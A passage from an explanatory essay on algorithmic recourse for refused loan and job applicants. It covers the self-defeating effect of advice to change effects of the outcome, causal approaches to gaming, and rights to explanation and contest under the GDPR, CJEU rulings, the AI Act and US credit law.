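The estimated chance of being qualified has fallen from 0.55 to about 0.43. This is below the threshold, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one all along. (König and colleagues print 0.48 because their calculation omits that only half of the original applicants have a degree. The conclusion is the same.) By the same arithmetic, the advice starts to fail once about 7% of the data comes from people who followed it.

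The company could avoid this by removing GitHub activity from its model. Rejected applicants who went on to get a degree would then be as likely to be qualified as any other graduate. But the model would reject everyone without a degree, whatever their autonomy, including people who are qualified, and its accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 55%.

Would the improvement-focused method have recommended the degree? The version that uses the full structural causal model would put this person's chance of becoming qualified at 18%, so it would not give the advice at any reasonable level of confidence. The version that needs only the causal graph would average over everyone and arrive at 55%. (Both figures follow from the definitions of the methods, though the paper doesn't give them.)

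The authors also prove that advice to change only causes is safe if the unobserved factors are redrawn between applications. It is also safe if those factors stay the same but enter the equations in a simple enough way, such as being added to the other causes in a linear model.

#### The college-grades test

To estimate how large the effect might be, König and colleagues used data on college students, where the model had to predict whether first-year grades would be above the median. They took a causal graph with one cause and one effect of the grades from earlier work and fitted linear equations to the data. They then simulated what would happen if rejected applicants followed the advice and made up a third of the data for the next model.

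After retraining, the acceptance rate among people who had followed the advice fell by 79 to 81 percentage points for counterfactual explanations and both versions of causal recourse. It did not fall for the improvement-focused method.

The researchers deliberately assumed that changing the effect took less effort than changing the cause. The older methods therefore recommended changing the effect, while the improvement-focused method recommended changing the cause. The test shows how much damage advice to change effects can do, but not how often causal recourse would give such advice if the effort were set realistically. Assuming that effects are easier to change is plausible, since automatic commits are easier than a master's degree and borrowing from a relative is easier than getting a raise. The damage also varied across the five simulated settings. The older methods' acceptance rates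 fell by 85 to 98 points in four of them, but by only 1 to 16 in the fifth.

### Can causal recourse reduce gaming?

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that causal recourse reduces gaming. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but they use "causal recourse" in a different sense. Their causal model includes the true outcome as well as the features, and they design the lender's model and the advice together.

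In their setup the lender scores people with a set of weights *w*, and the recommended action is the one that gives the best balance of higher score and lower effort. With a quadratic cost function this action is

*a* = (κ/2) *C*⁻¹ *G* *w*,

where *C* holds the costs of changing each feature, *G* describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The lender works out how these actions would change both the features and the true outcomes, retrains its model on the result, and repeats until the weights stop changing. The aim is a score that offers less reward for changes that don't improve the outcome. People still pursue a higher score, as they do under Karimi's method, but the lender has chosen the score with their response in mind.

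The two papers are compatible because König and colleagues show that advice can be self-defeating when it is based only on the features and the current model, and Avasarala and colleagues change both conditions.

Their evidence has limits, though. They assume that the lender knows the causal graph and that all effects are linear. The applicant's own features do not appear in the formula for *a*, so everyone gets the same recommendation instead of the individual advice that Karimi's method was designed to provide. In the experiments, they compare prediction errors with those of a model that ignores people's responses, but they do not measure gaming directly.

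The proof that retraining settles down also covers only very small responses, with κ below about 10⁻⁸. In practice, retraining often settled at much higher values. On Taiwanese credit card data it settled at every value tested, but on simulated loan data full retraining failed to settle when κ was 5 or more.

### What a lender would need to know

Preventing gaming requires more causal knowledge than Karimi's method does, and most lenders lack even what his method requires. The lender in the loan example needs to know not only how salary affects savings, but also whether having more savings makes people repay or whether careful people tend both to save and to repay. Its own records are poor evidence, because they don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hiring is harder, because employers may disagree about what "qualified" means.

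The results of König and colleagues also suggest a less demanding option, which is to keep causal recourse but limit its recommendations to changes in causes of the outcome. In the version that works from the causal graph, advice that guarantees a score of 0.5 would then give at least a 50% chance of improvement. The lender would not need the full equations, but would still have to know which features are causes and be confident there are no hidden common causes.

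## What do these limits mean for the rights to an explanation and to contest a decision?

So far the refused applicant has accepted the lender's standard and tried to meet it, but the applicant may think the decision is wrong. The lender may have recorded the wrong balance, or its model may count something against people that it shouldn't. Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision on such grounds and have it reviewed. Advice on how to score better does little to help a person do this.

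Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, saw that people want explanations of automated decisions for different reasons. They may want to understand the decision, to contest it, or to change their situation and get a better result next time. The authors argued that counterfactual explanations help with all of these. They also compared each aim with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and found that it does not directly address the aim of getting a better result next time. That is the aim Karimi's method serves. (They also anticipated his main criticism. Changing one thing, such as a career, may change others, such as income, and this can make a counterfactual explanation a poor guide to action.)

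### Explaining the model or advising the person

König and colleagues argue in their paper on improvement-focused recourse that people need different information to contest a decision than to act on it. To contest it, they need an accurate account of why the model produced it, while to act on it they need advice that leaves out whatever they can't change and includes facts about the world that the model does not contain.

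In the loan example, the causal advice is to get a $10,000 raise. This is wrong as a description of the lender's model, because a salary of $85,000 with the recorded balance of $25,000 scores only $210,000, and the lender would still refuse the loan. The raise works because the applicant's habits would also add $3,000 to their savings.

This matters if the bank has recorded the wrong balance. Suppose the applicant really has $31,000 in the bank, so that the correct score is 75,000 + 5 × 31,000 = $230,000. An applicant who is told that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough can see that the error changed the decision, but one who is told only about the raise has no particular reason to check the balance.

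Karimi and colleagues partly answer this in their survey by pointing out that the causal search yields an explanation as well as a recommendation. Here it also finds the profile the raise leads to, a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. The lender's model would accept that profile even if the assumed savings rate is wrong.

But the search covers only actions a person can take. If the model counts nationality against the applicant, nationality will never appear in the advice, even though the applicant may need to know about it to bring a challenge. König and colleagues add that the aims of contesting a decision and obtaining a favourable one do not always conflict, since a successful challenge can lead to a favourable decision.

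### What a lender in the EU must explain

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

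In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It rejected the argument that the agency only supplies a score and the lender makes the decision. The agency therefore has duties of its own towards the applicant. But it can't promise anyone a loan, so it can't guarantee recourse even if it explains its score perfectly.

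In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

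The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would qualify, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

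The ruling contradicts part of the legal analysis by Wachter and colleagues, who had read the GDPR as requiring only general information about how a system works and had found no explicit link between explanations and the right to contest. The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the result in their own case, mainly so that they can contest it. It also approved something much like the explanations Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

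An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must hand the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

It is less clear what should happen once somebody contests a decision. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities: a person decides afresh, a person decides with the algorithm's help, the algorithm decides again while a person checks the data and the processing, or the algorithm decides again on its own. If a person makes the new decision, it is not based solely on automated processing, so the applicant loses Article 22's protection for that decision.

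The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Hiring under the AI Act

It is harder to say whether Article 22 covers hiring decisions in which a recruiter looks at a candidate's score and then makes the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it applies to decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

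The Act's high-risk category includes systems used in employment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those that assess creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, did not postpone Article 86 itself. The right has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable. But the rules that classify hiring and credit systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

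An employer could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until the postponed rules apply. A rejected candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and that this list already exists. The employer's reading seems more likely to prevail, because the postponed rules are what make a listed system high-risk.

Article 86 does not entitle the candidate to a review. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, which can investigate the system, but a complaint is not an appeal against the employer's decision.

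### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to give the principal ones. These reasons can be fairly brief, since the official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

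Choosing the principal reason can also be difficult. In the loan example, the applicant falls short by $25,000 of salary or $5,000 of savings, and either could go in the letter. Karimi and colleagues quote a legal study that found no formal legal guidance on how to measure which reasons matter most.

| Law | Reasons for the decision | Review of the decision | Advice on what to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
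| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Required for solely automated decisions | Required on request if the basis is a contract or consent | Not required |
| AI Act, Articles 85 and 86 | Required for decisions based on high-risk systems, with the doubt about dates | Not required, though people can complain to a regulator | Not required |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Required | Not required | Not required |

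The survey by Karimi and colleagues mentions an argument that explanations and recommendations are a legal necessity under the GDPR. The 2025 ruling supports this argument for explanations but not for recommendations. The ruling also does not show that research on recourse influenced the court. The judges relied on legislation, earlier judgments, the Advocate General's opinion and official guidelines, and cited no computer science.

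Philosophers have used Karimi's work more directly. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) cite the survey for its distinction between explaining a decision and recommending an action. They use it to argue against treating recourse as the main goal of explanation, a conclusion Karimi and his co-authors did not draw.

### The case for recourse

Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano made the philosophical case for recourse in 2020. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh quote their claim that people with recourse can "reverse decisions across a range of counterfactual scenarios", and not just once. People build long-term plans out of smaller ones, so they need to know which steps will work. Someone who knows what would get them a mortgage can decide whether to change jobs this year or pay off a debt first. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reject the conclusion but accept that such advice can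 also increase people's trust in a system and give them a sense of control over it.

This is a good argument for giving people advice, but only if the advice works, because someone who spends two years on a plan that fails may be worse off than someone who had no plan. "A range of counterfactual scenarios" is a demanding standard. It presumably includes the lender retraining its model or the applicant saving less of a raise than expected, and least-effort advice leaves no margin for either. If agency is the reason to offer recourse, the applicant should at least hear how likely the advice is to work.

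### Choosing the explanation that suits the lender

In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's main example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Age weighed most in the decision, but a system designed to give useful advice will mention only debt and income, because applicants can't change their age. The applicant then works on paying off debts without learning that the role of age in the decision may be grounds for a legal challenge.

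The wider problem has been called explanation hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks significant. A single refusal may have thousands of counterfactual explanations. The institution can search through them for one that suits it, and can even give different people conflicting explanations.

Their other main worry is that advice shifts responsibility to the person who was refused. They compare it to the advice of a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations, and who tells the tenants the fire would not have spread if they had owned less furniture and several fountain walls.

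The comparison works because the landlord broke the rules. If a bank has refused someone fairly, telling them how to qualify does not blame them, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible. But an applicant who receives only advice can't tell whether the refusal was fair.

A lender could manipulate causal recourse even though a given causal graph and cost function usually yield one lowest-cost action, because the lender chooses both. In the German credit demonstration, doubling one assumed cost was enough to make the older method's advice and the causal method's equally costly. A lender that preferred either recommendation could adjust the costs until the system produced it, and the applicant would see only the result.

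Karimi and colleagues warn in their survey that an organisation may cherry-pick "the most socially acceptable explanation", and they suggest random audits by a regulator. They also consider requiring lenders to offer a minimum number of different options, but note that this conflicts with security, because every explanation reveals something about the model.

In the loan example, the applicant learns that the loan would have been approved with a salary of $100,000, which is $25,000 more than now, or a balance of $30,000, which is $5,000 more. An applicant who also knows that the model is a weighted sum of the two can work out the lender's whole rule, because $25,000 of salary must count as much as $5,000 of savings. Real models are harder to reconstruct, but the survey cites studies in which researchers built close copies from a small number of queries.

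Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would keep recourse, but they want every decision to come with an explanation of its main reasons, and any advice to be labelled a "recommendation". They admit they have no method for finding the main reasons and that such explanations would still be open to some hacking. Even so, their proposal fits the law better than advice alone, since EU and US law both require reasons.

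### What an accountable lender could do

A lender could promise to honour its advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest a contract that guarantees the loan to an applicant who meets the terms of the explanation within a set period. They also mention keeping the same model for that person's next application. König and colleagues argue that useful advice must either remain valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date.

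A lender can promise a loan for reaching a profile or for taking an action, and the difference matters a good deal. Wachter and colleagues describe a contract based on a profile, such as a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. An applicant who gets the $10,000 raise needed to reach that salary but saves only 20% of it would have a balance of $27,000 and get no loan. The lender could instead promise to lend to anyone who gets the raise, whatever happens to their savings. It would then carry the risk of its own causal model being wrong, and would have a reason to improve the model. This second promise is an inference from the critiques, and these authors do not propose it. It would also mean lending to some people whose scores are still too low, which may be bad for them as well as for the lender.

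Even the narrower promise covers people who game the model. A lender that promises a loan to anyone with $30,000 in the bank must also lend to an applicant who borrowed $5,000 from a relative to get there. It could avoid this by promising the loan only for specified actions that are likely to improve repayment, but most lenders lack the extra causal knowledge this requires. An employer with two vacancies can't promise a job to everyone who reaches the target, but it could still give a date and an honest estimate of the chances.

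Disclosing the assumptions behind the advice would take much less work. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that researchers publicly register in advance the assumptions and values built into their explanation methods, so that others can audit them. A lender could apply the same idea to each letter, though this is again an inference. Suppose the letter said, "This advice assumes that you will save 30% of any raise." An applicant who expects to save only 20% could see that a $10,000 raise will not be enough, and the lender could tell them they need a raise of $12,500. Unlike the lender, the applicant may have a fair idea of their savings rate.

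The lender could also record what happens to people who follow its advice. Plečko and colleagues propose collecting such records to make better predictions. A regulator could use the same records to check how often people who follow the advice get a loan and how often they then repay it, although neither figure would show what would have happened without the advice. For audits of individual refusals, the lender would need to know which model it was using at the time. Wachter and colleagues recommend either computing explanations when the decision is made or archiving a copy of the model.

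Recourse advice does not replace an appeal, because it is meant to help an applicant get a different decision later, not to correct a mistaken one. The GDPR already requires a way to contest many solely automated decisions, and that process should stay separate from the advice. An applicant with a wrong balance on file should not have to earn a raise to get the error corrected. A refusal letter could therefore first give the main reasons and the data behind them, then explain how to challenge the decision, and only then offer advice, with its assumptions and expiry date. Following the advice should not count as accepting that the refusal was right.
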